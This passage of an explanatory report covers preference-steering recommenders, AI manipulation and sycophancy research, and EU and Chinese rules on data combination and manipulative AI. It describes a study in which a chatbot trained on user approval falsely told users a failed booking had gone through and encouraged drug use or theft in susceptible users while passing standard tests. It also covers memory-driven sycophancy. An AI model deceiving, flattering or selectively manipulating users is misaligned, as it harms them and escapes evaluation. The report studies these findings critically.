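Giving up clicks in the middle can increase the total. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on right-wing ones. Showing eight right-wing articles instead of left-wing ones would therefore lose about 2.4 clicks. If this raised the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the simulation's maximum of 75%, the last 15 articles would get about 5.3 more clicks.

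Yet a much cruder strategy earned about as much by choosing at random for the first third of the session and then keeping to whichever source had done best. Training repeatedly led to steering even though a good score did not require it.

### A penalty for shifting preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to discourage such strategies. At each step, their recommender earns a reward for more than the user's current reaction:

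reward = r(xₜ,uₜ) + a·r(xₜ,u₀) + b·r(xₜ,uₜʳᵃⁿᵈ)

The second term measures how much the item would have appealed to the user at the start. The third measures how much it would appeal to the user if they had seen random recommendations instead, which stand in for having no recommender. If the app has turned Lin into a gossip fan, gossip still scores high on the first term but low on the other two.

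The simulated users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy more easily. Carroll and colleagues also made users with certain preferences more predictable, so a recommender could gain by moving people toward them. They compared several recommenders, giving the three terms equal weight in the penalized one:

| Recommender | Appeal to current preferences | Appeal to starting preferences | Appeal to preferences under random recommendations |
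|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate reward | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-term reward | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best with users whose preferences it had changed, so that they came to like things that would not have interested them before. The penalty largely prevented these changes, but it also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this drop as slight, but it is about 30%, and a company might not accept it voluntarily. The penalty would also discourage changes that people welcome, such as a new love of jazz.

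A platform cannot observe preferences directly, so it would need a model that estimates them from past choices. When the researchers trained such a model, it still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But it overestimated the unpenalized recommender's score across the three measures, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33.

In all of these simulations, the researchers wrote the rule by which recommendations change people. The results therefore show that a learning system can exploit such a rule, but they give little evidence about whether real people follow it. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice.

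A platform could measure how recommenders change users by randomly assigning some users to a recommender trained on immediate clicks and others to one trained on long-term engagement. If it then showed both groups the same varied selection for a week, any difference in what they chose would reflect a change in the users.

### Steering people in laboratory tasks

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan trained a neural network to imitate how people behave in a simple task. They used it to train a second system, the adversary, to push choices toward a target, and then tested the adversary on human participants.

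The adversary succeeded in all three tasks the researchers tried, in which people chose between options that might give a reward, held back a response, or dealt with another player. In the choice task, the adversary controlled when each option gave a reward, but it had to make both do so equally often. It could therefore influence people through the timing of rewards without making the target option better overall.

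This partly fills the gap left by the simulations, because a model of some people's behavior could steer other people. But the researchers gave the adversary its goal, and the tasks were short and artificial. The adversary also used behavior from the task itself, so the study does not show that records from other parts of a person's life would help.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers can train a chatbot to earn a thumbs-up from users for its replies, a simpler reward than long-term engagement. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the small model Llama 3 8B on such ratings, with other language models playing the users. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

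The chatbot had begun with safety training and at first behaved well in most situations, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to win approval. When a flight-booking tool failed, the chatbot told users that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. When users in therapy-like conversations wanted to take drugs or steal, it encouraged them.

Most people would presumably not reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Each user's description implied that the person either depended heavily on the chatbot and was easily convinced, or was independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. The result held when the susceptible users were not described as gullible.

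This selective behavior is hard to detect. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and instead steered more users away from booking.

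These results come from small 2024 models and invented users, so they don't show how often current chatbots behave this way. A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI later said the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have contributed.

However, people's ratings do not always favor flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human judgments about pairs of chatbot replies. In one, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The gap was slightly smaller in the second and almost zero in the third. It was often largest when agreement was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

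AI judges can also push chatbots toward agreeing with users. The same researchers, who work for Meta, had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness. Some of the instructions rewarded replies that validated the user's views, although nobody had asked for this. The researchers had picked 20 values because they seemed likely to have this effect. Small models trained to emphasize these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposite values.

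### How a profile could reveal who is susceptible

A model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its replies, so training can reward only tactics that work on raters in general. A chatbot trained on its own users' ratings may have information about each user. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, this information came from a description of the user. In a real assistant, it could come from a cross-domain profile.

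Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. Endorsing a bad plan gets a reward of +1 from them and −1 from everyone else, and honest advice gets the reverse. If the assistant can't tell users apart, honest advice averages +0.96, compared with −0.96 for endorsing the plan. Endorsing the plan has the higher expected reward only with users who are more likely than not to be susceptible.

Now suppose a certain pattern in bank records appears in 90% of susceptible users and 5% of others. Among users with the pattern, the share who are susceptible is:

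(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27%

That is too low, so honest advice still earns more. If the user's messages hold a second clue, equally accurate and independent of the first within each group, the share among users with both is:

(0.02 × 0.90²) / (0.02 × 0.90² + 0.98 × 0.05²) = 87%

Manipulating this group would be profitable, but neither set of records alone would have been enough to identify it. If the second clue added no information to the first, the share would stay at 27%.

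Real clues may be much weaker than these. Spending records predict personality only slightly better than chance, and susceptibility to a chatbot could be just as hard to infer. But a chatbot can also learn from the conversation, and it needs to identify only some susceptible users for targeting to be worthwhile. Nobody has run the experiment with people's actual records. Meta's Muse agent keeps a profile of the user and notes on which prompts work. This is the information such learning would use, but it is not evidence that Meta trains the agent to win approval.

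### When a platform's data helps or harms buyers

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models when a platform would profit from using its data against buyers. In the model, each product is either good or bad, and buyers learn which from experience. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning their faults stay hidden for a while. The paper's example is mobile games that let new players win early and charge them later.

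The platform offers one product at a time. It knows from the behavior of similar users which products will seem glossy to a particular user. The user knows that glossy products exist, but not that the platform can identify them. Users therefore learn nothing from the platform's choice of product, and pay a price equal to the value they expect from it.

How long the gloss lasts determines who gains from the data. If it wears off quickly, a glossy product soon disappoints, so the platform does better by offering something else, and buyers benefit. If it lasts, buyers grow more confident in the bad product the longer they use it, and the platform can raise the price.

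Suppose Lin is choosing between two subscriptions, each worth $100 a month if it is good and nothing if it is bad. She gives each a 50% chance of being good and knows that half of all bad products are glossy. Without gloss, a bad product gives itself away after a month on average. The platform knows that B is glossy, and therefore bad, and that A is not, which gives A a two-thirds chance of being good. If gloss never wears off, Lin's confidence after t months without bad news is:

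0.5 / (0.75 + 0.25e⁻ᵗ)

This rises from 50% toward 67%, so the price of a worthless product climbs from $50 toward $67. The platform switches to the other subscription if the first one disappoints her. With future money discounted at 10% a month, the formulas in a longer version of the paper, *A model of behavioral manipulation* (2023), give these monthly averages:

| How long gloss lasts | Shown first | Platform earns | Lin gains or loses |
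|---|---|---|---|
| Forever | A | $64.70 | +$1.97 |
| Forever | B | $64.94 | −$64.94 |
| No time at all | A | $66.48 | +$0.19 |
| No time at all | B | $64.92 | −$4.31 |

When gloss disappears at once, the platform earns most by showing A, which is also better for Lin. When gloss lasts forever, the platform earns most by showing B, but it makes only 24 cents more a month, while Lin is about $67 worse off. Because the platform gains so little from showing B, even a small penalty for selling bad products could reverse its choice in this example.

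Acemoglu and colleagues also find that offering more products can hurt buyers when gloss is long-lasting. If there are already enough products and buyers consider them about equally promising, each new one makes the platform more likely to have a glossy product to offer.

The result depends on buyers not suspecting anything. If they understood what the platform knew, they could treat any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, and the platform would be unable to use its data. The model also assumes that the data identify gloss perfectly and reveal nothing else about quality, although the researchers state that their main results hold if they relax this assumption. The model does not include the number of domains. A second domain would matter if it helped the platform find people who respond to products as Lin does. The platform could then use it to protect her or to exploit her, depending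 on how long the gloss lasts.

### Assistant memory and sycophancy

Tests from 2025 and 2026 offer more direct evidence on how personal information changes an assistant's behavior. Many assistants store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. If Lin's assistant has stored the fact that she badly wants to leave her job, it might be less likely to tell her that she can't afford to.

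*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. Over two weeks, 38 American students each asked a chatbot about 90 everyday questions. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the poster had done anything wrong.

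Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time when it had no information about the student. Adding a memory profile condensed from the student's conversations raised this by an estimated 45 percentage points, compared with 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Giving these three models the full conversations instead raised their rates by only 2 to 12 points. GPT-5.1's rate did not change significantly with either the profile or the full conversations.

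The profiles may not explain the whole effect, because they came with an instruction to personalize the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profiles. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations that had nothing to do with the student. Such conversations raised the rate for Llama 4 Scout by 15 points.

In the same study, the model's explanations of political topics reflected the student's own views more when the model could infer those views correctly from the conversations. The difference was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

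The later study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues covered 14 models and distinguished justified from unjustified agreement. The models answered 3,298 messages written for invented people and designed to elicit agreement when the models should have objected or added a qualification. Placing the matching person's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

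Somebody else's profile had little effect, so the models did not agree merely because they had a profile to read. But the researchers had written each message to suit a particular invented person, which may have made the matching profile unusually relevant. The matching profile also had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message.

How a system stores memories can also affect how sycophantic it is. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested models with chat histories in which users had voiced misconceptions. Models that used memory systems were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier chats directly. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts to remember, possibly because it can keep a user's mistaken claim and drop the assistant's correction. The researchers proposed two remedies, one of which was to include the assistant's side of the conversation.

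A belief stored in a chatbot's memory can affect its answers even when the user does not repeat it. *PersistBench* (2026) tested models on objective questions that put no pressure on them, while their memory contained a false or extreme view the user had expressed. The models tended to echo that view. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests for a related failure, in which an old preference or decision affects the answer to a new task that should be decided by current facts.

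These studies measured what models wrote but didn't check whether it changed anyone's beliefs or choices. Sycophancy differs from the steering in the e-book experiments because it usually pushes people further in a direction they already favor. It could still harm Lin if she quits her job after an assistant with information about how much she wants to leave doesn't mention the rent.

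## European rules on combining data and on manipulative AI

European law has separate rules for combining a person's records and for using them to influence that person. A company that wanted to combine Lin's payments with her dinner orders would need a legal ground, often her consent. Other rules would limit how it could use the combined records to advertise to her, rank what she sees or push her toward a choice. The strictest rule on combining records grew out of a German case against Facebook.

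### The German Facebook case

Before 2019, Facebook (now Meta) required users to let it link their Facebook accounts to data from its other services, such as Instagram, and from outside websites and apps. In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ruled that the company could combine this data only with a user's separate consent and could not exclude people who refused.

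The authority argued that Facebook dominated social networking in Germany, so people who disliked its terms had no comparable service to switch to. Users had agreed to the terms, but the authority found that their consent was not voluntary. Herbert Smith Freehills' *German FCO forces Facebook to change its data collection policy* quotes the authority's president, Andreas Mundt, who called the consent "an obligatory tick in the box". The order did not cover data that Facebook collected on Facebook itself.

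Mundt also argued that combining data sources had helped Facebook build a unique database on each user and so gain market power. He described the remedy as an "internal divestiture" of Facebook's data, according to PYMNTS's *Germany decision of Facebook proceeding published*.

Facebook appealed. A court in Düsseldorf suspended the order, Germany's Federal Court of Justice lifted the suspension in 2020, and the Düsseldorf court then referred questions to the EU Court of Justice. The EU court ruled in July 2023, in case C-252/21. According to *Meta* (2023), a summary by the law firm VBB, a competition authority may consider whether a dominant company complies with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, but must seek to cooperate with the data protection authorities.

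The court also held that Meta's interest in selling personalized ads did not justify using the data without consent. A dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its dominance makes it harder to show that people agreed freely. Users must be able to refuse processing that the service does not need and still get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". The mention of a fee became important four months later, when Meta introduced a paid version.

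The case ended in October 2024, when Meta withdrew its appeal and the order became final, more than five and a half years after the authority issued it. The Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) lists the changes that Meta had made or promised. A settings page called the Accounts Center lets users choose which Meta accounts to connect. A separate setting controls whether Meta combines their Facebook data with data from outside websites and apps. Whatever users choose, Meta may still combine data for security purposes for a limited time.

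The authority considered these measures good enough to close the case but did not rule on whether Meta complied with other laws. By then, the EU had made the main idea a general rule for the largest platforms.

### Consent to combine data under the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to gatekeepers, companies that the European Commission designates because many businesses depend on them to reach customers. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it has a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and runs a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. By the end of 2025 it had designated seven companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

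Designation also names particular services, called core platform services. Meta's are Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and its advertising service. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper needs a user's consent to:

- use personal data from other companies' services that rely on its core platform services, in order to provide advertising;
- combine data from a core platform service with data from its other services or from third parties;
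- use data from a core platform service in another service that it provides separately, or the reverse;
- sign people in to its other services in order to combine their data.

Consent has the same meaning as in the GDPR. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. If Lin refuses, the gatekeeper may ask again for the same purpose no more than once a year. It must also offer her a less personalized but equivalent version of the service. The law's recitals, which explain how to read it, allow that version to be worse only as a direct result of not having the data. For example, if Lin keeps her Instagram and Facebook accounts separate, she may lose the option of posting to both at once.

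If Meta offered its Muse agent in the EU, it would need a person's consent to use their Instagram data in the agent, because Instagram is a designated service under the Digital Markets Act. Article 5(2) of the act does not restrict data sharing between two services of a company that is not a gatekeeper, however much the combined data reveals, though the GDPR would still apply.

The Commission also removed Facebook Marketplace from the list of designated services in April 2025, and in June 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the DMA should not cover Marketplace, according to The Irish Times' *Meta scores a rare win on EU regulation* (2026). The consent rule may still apply to Marketplace data, because if Marketplace is a separate service, combining its data with Facebook's still involves a designated service.

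### Pay or consent

In November 2023 Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users in the EU a choice between accepting personalized ads and paying a monthly subscription to see no ads. In April 2025 the Commission decided that this breached the DMA and fined Meta €200 million. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) explains that users who did not want Meta to combine their data had no free, less personalized version to choose. The fine was about 1.3% of the legal maximum, which Barczentewicz, a critic of the decision, puts at €15.2 billion in *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?*.

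Meta had already added a free version with less personalized ads in November 2024, and the Commission reserved judgment on it. Under threat of further penalties, Meta changed the choice screens in June 2025 and again in January 2026. According to Meta (2026), people who choose ads over the subscription must now also choose between personalized and less personalized ads, and from March 2026 they could no longer dismiss the question. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes this as the first time Meta's social networks had offered such a choice, which suggests the Commission did not think the 2024 version offered an effective choice.

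The European consumer organization BEUC argues that the new version still breaks the law. Its *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) acknowledges that Meta made one clear improvement by removing the message that told people they were "all set" before they reached the less personalized option. But the option still appears only in a later step, and Meta describes it less favorably. The new screens also carry over each person's earlier setting. For most people that was probably personalized ads, because they had never reached the screen where they could change it.

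BEUC also objects to ad breaks, which interrupt people who choose less personalized ads. Missing data might make an ad less relevant, but it does not force a company to interrupt anyone. Meta could answer that less relevant ads earn less and that it has to recover the lost revenue. Whether regulators accept this argument depends on how they read "equivalent". Barczentewicz reports that the Commission is willing to disregard the economic cost of enforcement to gatekeepers, in which case it would probably reject Meta's argument.

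The dispute remains unresolved. heise online's *DMA* reported in December 2025 that the Commission did not consider the case closed, and the Commission planned to collect evidence on how many people chose each option and what effects the choices had. Meta maintains that the free option goes beyond what the law requires and has appealed against the fine. As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have decided whether the January version is lawful.

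Guidance on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together was also unfinished at last report. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, issued a draft in October 2025. Under the draft, as quoted by BEUC, the alternative should not differ "in terms of performance, experience and conditions of access". The law firm Taylor Wessing says the draft also covers combining user data to train AI models. The consultation drew more than 100 responses (European Commission, *Commission and EDPB publish contributions to the consultation*, 2026). In May the Commission confirmed it expected to publish the final version by the end of 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR*, 2026).

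### Recommendations and ads under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) limits what online platforms may do with a profile, whether or not it combines several domains. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests, behavior or finances. A platform can meet this requirement with a feed sorted by date or popularity. It may leave the profiled version on by default, so the rule protects only people who find the option and use it. (Chinese law also gives people a way to opt out.)

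Two limits on advertising apply regardless of what the user chooses. Platforms may not target ads using profiles based on sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. They also may not show ads based on profiling to anyone they know with reasonable certainty to be a minor.

The EU Court of Justice has held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly. In the Facebook case, it applied this to records of visits to certain websites. In 2024, it ruled that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when no prescription is needed. Lin's pharmacy purchases and a pattern of halal or kosher dinners could therefore be off limits for advertising.

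The DSA also bans platforms from designing their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users, and it can apply to other forms of steering. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Instagram and Facebook broke the law with features that encourage addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*.

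### The AI Act's bans on manipulation

The AI Act has banned two kinds of influence since February 2025. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Unlike the DMA, the Act applies to companies of any size.

To establish a breach of the first ban, an authority has to show that:

- the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
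- these materially distorted someone's behavior, or had that aim, by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision;
- the person was led to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- the result caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The authority does not have to identify a manipulative technique, but it still has to show distorted behavior and actual or likely significant harm.

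In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, these bans cover process harm only when outcome harm follows or is likely. In the e-book experiments, for example, the assistants hid their goal and changed what about a third of shoppers chose, but a slightly less enjoyable novel hardly counts as significant harm. Consumer law, which requires companies to disclose advertising, would be a better tool against such hidden promotion.

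A company does not have to intend the harm. In its February 2025 guidelines on the bans, the Commission recognizes that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training, including from human feedback. The bans could therefore cover a chatbot like the one Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval. The guidelines are not binding, and a court could read "purposefully" more narrowly.

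In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act and the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal left the two bans unchanged. The European Data Protection Board is also preparing guidelines with the Commission on how the AI Act and data protection law interact, according to its *109th Plenary meeting*.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would fill some of the gaps. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each country applies through its own legislation, with one regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the proposal, and it would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

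EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would extend the ban on manipulative interfaces from online platforms to every business with an online interface. It would also extend the DSA's two advertising limits to other businesses. It would ban personalized prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm when the seller is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine businesses up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

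The Commission's impact assessment had favored a broader ban on personalized ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising does not include one. The proposal also defines vulnerability narrowly. Apart from disability, age and credulity, the definition covers only a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the digital rights group EDRi, criticizes this approach in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation, since money worries, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. The proposal also has rules for AI agents that act on people's behalf. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the proposal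 would protect people well enough from such agents or from personalized prices.

### A loan offer at the right moment

Suppose Lin lives in the EU and one company handles both her payments and her food orders. Its assistant learns that she is most likely to accept credit when her balance is low and she has ordered dinner to the office after nine. On one such evening, a week before payday, it offers her a €500 loan. The price is legal and the assistant states it clearly.

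| Law | When it applies | What would make the offer unlawful | How the offer could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The company processes Lin's personal data | It has no valid legal ground, or continues after she objects to marketing | She gave specific, informed consent |
| DMA | A gatekeeper uses data from a designated service | It joined the records without valid consent | The company is not a gatekeeper, or neither service is designated |
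| DSA limits on ads | An online platform shows her an ad | The profile used sensitive data | The profile used only her balance and delivery times, or the assistant is not a platform |
| DSA recommender option | A very large platform recommends the loan | She had no option without profiling | She left profiling on |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any business deals with a consumer | It knowingly exploited a grave circumstance to influence her | Being short of money before payday is not grave enough |
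| AI Act | Any company supplies or uses the AI system | It manipulated her or exploited a listed vulnerability, with significant harm likely | She can repay the loan without trouble |

The rules on combining data are easier to enforce than the AI Act's rules on manipulation because the company has to show that it complied. If it relies on Lin's consent, it must be able to prove she gave it. Under the AI Act, the authority would have to prove that the timing distorted her decision, which is much harder.

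Alipay's cash-loan experiment shows why. If the 12.5% rise from better-timed calls means 112.5 borrowers for every 100 there would have been otherwise, about one in nine borrowed because of the timing, and nobody could tell which ones. A regulator could prove that the timing affected the group, but not that it affected Lin or impaired anyone's judgment.

The AI Act's other ban, on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, is a weak fit for Lin's case. She is short of money, but the recitals give extreme poverty as an example of a vulnerable situation, and an office worker waiting for her salary is far from that. The case would be stronger if the assistant sought out people already in serious debt and offered them ruinously expensive loans. The Commission's guidelines give a similar example, ads for predatory financial products aimed at people in desperate financial situations. Harm can also build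 up over time, so a loan every month could meet the ban's harm requirement when a single loan would not.

Existing consumer law prohibits businesses from knowingly exploiting a grave misfortune to influence a decision, even if no significant harm results. A detailed profile could help prove a breach by showing what the company knew. If Lin's messages revealed that her father had just died, and the assistant used this to time the offer, the company could not easily claim ignorance.

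A 2023 credit directive, which EU countries were due to apply from November 20, 2026, requires lenders to tell people when an offer is personalized through automated processing. It also bars lenders from granting credit that nobody asked for. Neither rule stops a lender from timing an offer for when a person is likely to be tempted.

Now suppose the assistant comes from an independent company, and Lin connected her bank and delivery accounts to it herself. Unless that company is a gatekeeper, the DMA does not restrict how it combines the records. Lin's private conversations with the assistant may also fall outside the DSA, whose platform rules cover services that spread users' content to the public. The GDPR still applies, and Lin does not consent to the use of her bank records to sell her a loan by letting the assistant pay her bills.

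### The companies' case and the regulators' reply

Meta argues that personalized ads bring "huge benefits" to users, advertisers and the European economy. Its own experiment supports the claim about advertisers, since each additional customer cost them 31% more without data on purchases made elsewhere. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already covers the harms it wants to address, according to *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (Goutbeek, 2025).

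The regulators reply that people who value personalization can still choose it. Neither the German order nor the DMA bans combining data, and the Commission says users have a right to "full and effective choice". This is a good answer to the claim that the rules take useful services away from people who want them. But it does not address the financial harm to a small business whose potential customers refuse tracking, or the effect on users if platforms recover lost revenue by showing more ads. The data's high value to advertisers also does not show that users benefit.

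The Commission gives weight to companies' arguments when it writes new rules. While preparing the Digital Fairness Act, it considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximizing features, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, by default. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that it rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. The proposal instead mostly requires companies to let users turn the features off, although 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design had favored letting people opt in. She warns that this could repeat what happened with cookie banners, where companies made refusal tedious and the resulting frustration became an argument against privacy law.

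## Chinese and American rules on personalized recommendations and prices

China's rules apply to some of the companies that have gone furthest in combining records, including Ant Group with its combined Alipay profiles. European law requires the largest platforms to get consent before they combine data. Chinese law focuses more on how companies use profiles, and the newest American rules mostly concern prices.

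### The right to switch personalization off

The *Personal Information Protection Law of China*, which took effect in November 2021, requires a company to have consent or another legal ground to process personal data, and to get separate consent before passing the data to another company.

Article 24 requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. According to the translation in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information*, companies may not use such decisions to impose "unreasonable differential treatment" in prices or other terms. Companies that use automated decisions for marketing must also offer either an option that ignores the person's characteristics or a convenient way to refuse.

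In March 2022, China added more detailed rules with its *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project. Companies must let users turn off either the targeting or the recommendations altogether, and must act on that choice immediately. Users can also choose or delete the tags that a recommender uses to describe them, such as "car owner". The regulation forbids algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending, and repeats the ban on unreasonable price differences.

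Neither Article 24 nor the 2022 regulation stops a super-app from combining data on Lin's payments, trips and dinners. If she turns personalization off, the app has to stop using her characteristics to choose what it recommends, but doing so does not require the app to delete her profile or stop using it to score her for a loan.

Control over tags may not help Lin much either. Alipay's newest system describes each user with 128 numbers, and she couldn't recognize any one of them as "owns a car" and delete it. Even if the app showed her such a tag and she removed it, a model could still infer that she owns a car from her visits to a fueling mini-app.

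The ban on inducing excessive spending is in one way broader than the EU's ban on manipulative AI, because a regulator does not have to identify a manipulative technique or show significant harm. But the regulation does not define "excessive", so it is unclear whether the ban would cover the extra borrowing that Alipay's better-timed calls caused.

Under the 2022 regulation, a company that refuses to correct a violation faces a fine of at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) where no other law sets a penalty. The Personal Information Protection Law allows far larger fines for grave violations, up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

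### How the switch works in practice

When the regulation took effect, a Chinese technology writer looked for the switch to turn off algorithmic recommendations in several major apps, including the shopping app Taobao and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Even this IT professional needed some time to find the switches, according to *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, CSIS's translation of the writer's article. The writer suggested requiring apps to ask permission before personalizing anything.

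That was one person's experience in 2022, and the apps may have changed since. But companies still have an incentive to hide the switch, because sales from Alibaba's homepage were far lower without personal data.

Regulators and platforms do not appear to have published how many people use the switch. Even a reliable count would be hard to interpret, since people may leave personalization on because they like it or because they never found the setting. A platform could separate these explanations by asking a random group of users to choose whether to keep personalization on when they open the app. If 40% of this group turned it off, compared with 3% of other users, the hidden setting would explain most of the difference.

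### China's pricing rules

Chinese shoppers have long complained of "big data discrimination", in which an app charges some customers more because their data suggests they are willing to pay more. Two sets of rules that took effect in 2026 address this more specifically than the 2022 regulation.

The first took effect on February 1 and governs how platforms write and apply their own rules. It bars them from using data or algorithms to charge different prices for the same product under similar conditions, according to Xin's *China tightens oversight of online platform rules, curbs price discrimination*. The official text, 国家市场监督管理总局、国家互联网信息办公室's *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), also covers social networks and livestreaming services that let businesses sell through them, so a super-app with such sales is covered even if it calls itself a messaging service.

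The second set, on pricing, took effect on April 10 and will last five years. According to Allen & Gledhill's *China's new internet platform pricing rules* (2026), a law firm's summary, platforms and merchants may not use factors such as a customer's willingness to pay, ability to pay, preferences and buying habits to set different prices under equivalent conditions without adequate transparency. If customers pay different prices, the seller must display the rules that determine them. Platforms must also label paid placements in rankings as advertising, and sellers must notify customers before each automatic renewal payment.

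Suppose a travel app charges Lin 600 yuan for a hotel room and her coworker 540 yuan for an identical one, because Lin's records show that she rarely compares prices. If the app hides this from her, it breaks the pricing rules. If it openly offers new customers 60 yuan off and her coworker is one, the difference is probably legal. The summary is less clear about whether the app could charge Lin more if it told her plainly that people who don't compare prices pay more, since the ban applies to price differences without adequate transparency.

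China Daily reported that the three responsible agencies had found pricing problems at some platforms and in April told platforms to correct them. This is evidence that the agencies are supervising platforms, but it doesn't show whether personalized price differences have become rarer. To find out, researchers would need to compare the prices that different customers saw for the same product before and after the rules took effect.

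### Emotional manipulation by AI companions

China has also regulated AI services that simulate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The measures took effect on July 15, 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The measures prohibit excessively catering to users, making them emotionally dependent, and emotionally manipulating them into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

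The measures also require a provider to get the user's explicit consent before sharing conversations with others, unless the law provides otherwise, and separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information in them. Users must be able to copy and delete their chat history. These limits matter for cross-domain profiles because people may tell an AI companion things that no payment record would contain.

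However, the measures exclude customer service, work assistants and other services without continuing emotional interaction. They would probably not cover an assistant that praises a sponsored novel and then places the order, although that assistant could also be manipulative. The boundary will be hard to apply to a general assistant that both discusses Lin's worries and books her hotels.

Before the measures took effect, Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns the short-video app Douyin and the AI app Doubao, announced that they would remove user-created companions from their AI apps (Lv, 2026, *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*). Both companies cited uncertainty about the rules, and many users were unhappy. So the rules changed which products people could use, but there is no comparable evidence on whether the remaining products manipulate people less.

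### The Doubao phone

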